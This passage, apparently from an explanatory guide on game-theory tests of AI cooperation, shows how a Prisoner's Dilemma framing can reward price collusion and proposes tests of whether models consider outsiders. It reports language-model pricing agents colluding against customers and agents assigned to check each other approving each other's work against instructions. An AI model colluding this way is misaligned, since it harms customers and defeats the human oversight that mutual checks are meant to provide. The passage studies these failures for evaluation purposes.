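Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse. An old model's failures in Stag Hunt may therefore be a poor guide to how later models will behave, while its defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma may still be relevant.

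The two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma may also be price-fixers. Suppose two online shops sell the same download, which costs nothing to supply. 100 customers would buy it at $2, but only 80 would at $3. Customers choose the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match.

| | Charge $3 (C) | Charge $2 (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $3 (C)** | $120, $120 | $0, $200 |
| **Charge $2 (D)** | $200, $0 | $100, $100 |

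This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a test scored on the players' total earnings would rate both shops charging $3 as the best outcome. Together the shops earn $40 more than if both charged $2, but the 80 remaining customers pay $80 more in total and another 20 go without something they wanted. Customers are better off when both shops defect by charging $2, even though each shop earns less.

The remedies in the previous section would help the price-fixers too. With grim trigger, the shops can sustain the high price if the chance of another round is at least (200 − 120)/(200 − 100), or 0.8, which shops that reset their prices every day easily meet. A contract that fined the cheaper shop would also sustain the high price. Hammond and colleagues point out that pricing programs may learn to collude without their developers intending it, and that existing law may not cover such cases. German petrol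 stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. *When Guardrails Look Effective* cites research in which language-model pricing agents also colluded, but behaved differently after seemingly harmless changes to the prompt.

Cooperation can also defeat safety measures that depend on one AI system checking another. In 2026, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported on experiments in which language-model agents were assigned to check each other's work but came to approve it together, against their instructions.

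The games may be meant to describe only the players, and most matrix versions show just two payoffs per cell, so the models can't protect people who don't appear in the problem. A tester can add outsiders by presenting the game as a story. Until the tester specifies who else is affected, the cooperation rate doesn't show whether cooperating was morally good.

A tester can check whether a model takes outsiders into account by giving it two stories with the same payoffs. In one, two agents share a quota and nobody else is involved, while in the other they set prices for customers. The game should be repeated, with a 95% chance of another round, and the prompt should tell the model that the other agent will cooperate until the model defects. Steady cooperation then earns $2,400 on average in the pricing table, and undercutting from the start earns $2,100, so a selfish agent would keep prices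 high. An agent that shares the quota but undercuts its rival on price is giving up profit, and distrust can't explain that choice. An agent that cooperates in both stories is a good partner but may harm customers by keeping prices high.
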